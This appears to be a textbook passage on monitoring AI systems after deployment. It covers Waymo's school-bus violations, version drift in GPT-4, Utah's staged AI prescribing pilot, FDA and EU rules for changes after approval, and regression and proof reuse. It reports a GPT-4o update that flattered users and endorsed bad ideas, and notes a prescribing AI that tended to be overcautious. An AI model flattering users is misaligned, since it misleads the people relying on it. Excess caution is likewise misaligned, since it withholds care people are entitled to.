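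The driving record doesn't settle the question of deaths. The mileage estimate requires 275 million miles without a death, even if the software never changes. The record combines many software versions, and adding their miles together assumes that no update made the cars less safe.

An average injury rate can also hide a specific fault. In late 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymos had illegally passed stopped school buses 19 times that school year. Several of the violations came after Waymo had updated the software to correct the problem. Waymo issued a recall that December. The violations did not noticeably change the injury rate, because the cars had not hit a child. A city deciding whether to allow the taxis would need both the crash record and a separate test of rare situations like this one.

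### Hosted language models that change between versions

Customers use a hosted language model over the internet, so the supplier can change it without any action on their part. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the March and June versions of GPT-4 the same questions. Accuracy on whether numbers were prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of the model's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

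Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the first test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so neither was really checking, and the apparent collapse in ability was a change in the usual answer. The programs failed mostly because the June version put formatting marks around the code. A customer's software that ran that code directly would still have broken, even if the model had become better at programming. A change in behaviour can therefore invalidate a customer's tests without any loss of ability.

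Suppliers can miss such changes too. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It had done well in automatic evaluations and trials with a small group of users. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and gave more weight to the favourable results.

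An AI system's answers can get worse after release even if the model does not change. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving software made some of Claude's answers worse. In the worst hour, one fault affected 16% of requests to one model. Anthropic's regular evaluations did not show the problem clearly, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes. Users' complaints helped reveal it.

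Customers can protect themselves by choosing a fixed version where the supplier offers one, and by running their own tests every day. A fixed version would have prevented the first two problems but not the third.

### Utah's staged checking

Utah is trying a way to introduce a medical AI under close supervision that loosens as evidence accumulates. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in which an AI prescribes acne treatments to adults, as Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient receives it. For patients 101 to 500, the AI prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions afterwards. After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

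The AI chooses only from approved topical treatments and does not handle severe acne, which limits the harm it can do. The restriction applies to outputs, so it holds however the model behaves.

If physicians find no fault in the first 100 cases, the 3/*n* rule excludes a failure rate above about 3%, with 95% confidence. After 500 cases without a fault, the limit falls to about 0.6%. A dangerous error that occurs once in 1,000 patients has a 90% chance of not appearing in the first 100 cases and a 61% chance of not appearing in the first 500.

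The AI and the reviewers are also unlikely to agree in all 100 cases. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in earlier real cases, according to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026). If the agreement rate is exactly 96%, the chance of 100 agreements in a row is under 2%. Four disagreements would be more typical, and that result is compatible with a true disagreement rate of almost 9%. Two good dermatologists may also disagree about acne, so the reviewers have to decide which disagreements count as failures.

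ASCO AI in Oncology describes the second stage as covering 500 patients, while Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, refers to the first 500 prescriptions. The difference matters statistically because several prescriptions for one patient are not independent tests. Reviewing a prescription also can't show how the patient's skin reacts weeks later, and a physician who sees the AI's choice first may be inclined to accept it.

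The last stage mainly guards against later deterioration. If the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a week and starts making errors in 1% of them, physicians who check 50 a week have about a 40% chance of seeing an error in any given week. Detection would take two or three weeks on average, and by then 20 or 30 patients would have received a faulty prescription.

Utah's contract with the company, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), lasts 12 months. Any change to the agreed methods and safety protocol requires written approval signed by all parties. The contract also forbids the company from disclaiming liability for harm and states that Utah does not endorse the product. It waives only state rules, and Sara Gerke, a law professor interviewed by ASCO AI in Oncology, asked whether the app is also a medical device that needs review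 by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

In an earlier Utah pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. The State of Utah reported that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other and that the AI tended to be too cautious. The pilot nevertheless removed one drug from its list, and an outside evaluation has begun. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) records that 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board had signed a letter of concern in April 2026.

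### Rules for changes after approval

If every retraining required a new approval, manufacturers would put off improvements. Under a 2022 US law, the FDA can instead approve a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. According to the FDA's December 2024 guidance, the plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will make and test each one, and assesses their risks and benefits. The manufacturer may then make those changes without a new application, provided the device keeps its intended use.

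For example, a plan for a chest X-ray model might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided the new version misses no more cases than the old one on a protected test set. The plan wouldn't normally cover adding a new disease. This approach works best for changes the manufacturer can foresee and doesn't help much with sudden ones, such as the arrival of COVID-19.

The EU's AI Act has a similar provision. A substantial change to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, but for a system that keeps learning, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. Providers must also collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, and report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days, or sooner in the most serious cases.

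The 2024 text of the EU AI Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so manufacturers should plan from the current version of the Act. The EU's separate rules on medical devices already cover devices with AI and have required surveillance after sale since 2021.

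### Making repeated checks affordable

Regression testing is the easiest way to check a new version. Engineers rerun the old tests and look for cases that used to pass and now fail. Suppose a new road-sign classifier corrects 150 of the old version's errors on 10,000 photographs and makes 50 new ones. Accuracy rises by one percentage point, but if most of the 50 are stop signs at night, the new version may be more dangerous. A manufacturer can therefore set separate limits on new errors for the most important signs. Rerunning the old tests takes little work because the labels already exist. Adding recent cases takes more, but without them the tests gradually stop resembling the conditions of use.

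Engineers can sometimes reuse a proof as well. The small network used earlier to explain proof tools computes *y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂, where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are each between 0 and 1. A tool has proved that *y* ≤ 1, and the requirement is only that *y* ≤ 1.5. Suppose retraining changes the output to

*y*′ = 1.1*h*₁ + 0.9*h*₂.

The difference between the two outputs is 0.1*h*₁ − 0.1*h*₂, which can't exceed 0.1. So *y*′ ≤ 1.1, and the requirement still holds without a new proof of the whole network. If retraining had changed the weights by 0.6 instead of 0.1, this argument would give only *y*′ ≤ 1.6, and the engineers would need a new proof.

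When the margin is too small for this, a tool can still reuse its earlier division of the problem into cases. Branch and bound spends much of its time finding which ReLUs to split, and a slightly changed network usually needs similar splits. In 2023, Shubham Ugare and colleagues introduced IVAN, a tool that starts from the old tree of cases and removes splits that helped little. On average, it was 2.4 times as fast as starting over for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for the ACAS Xu networks. They tested it on small changes, such as storing the weights with fewer digits. Retraining on a lot of new data can change the weights much more, so the old splits may be of little help.
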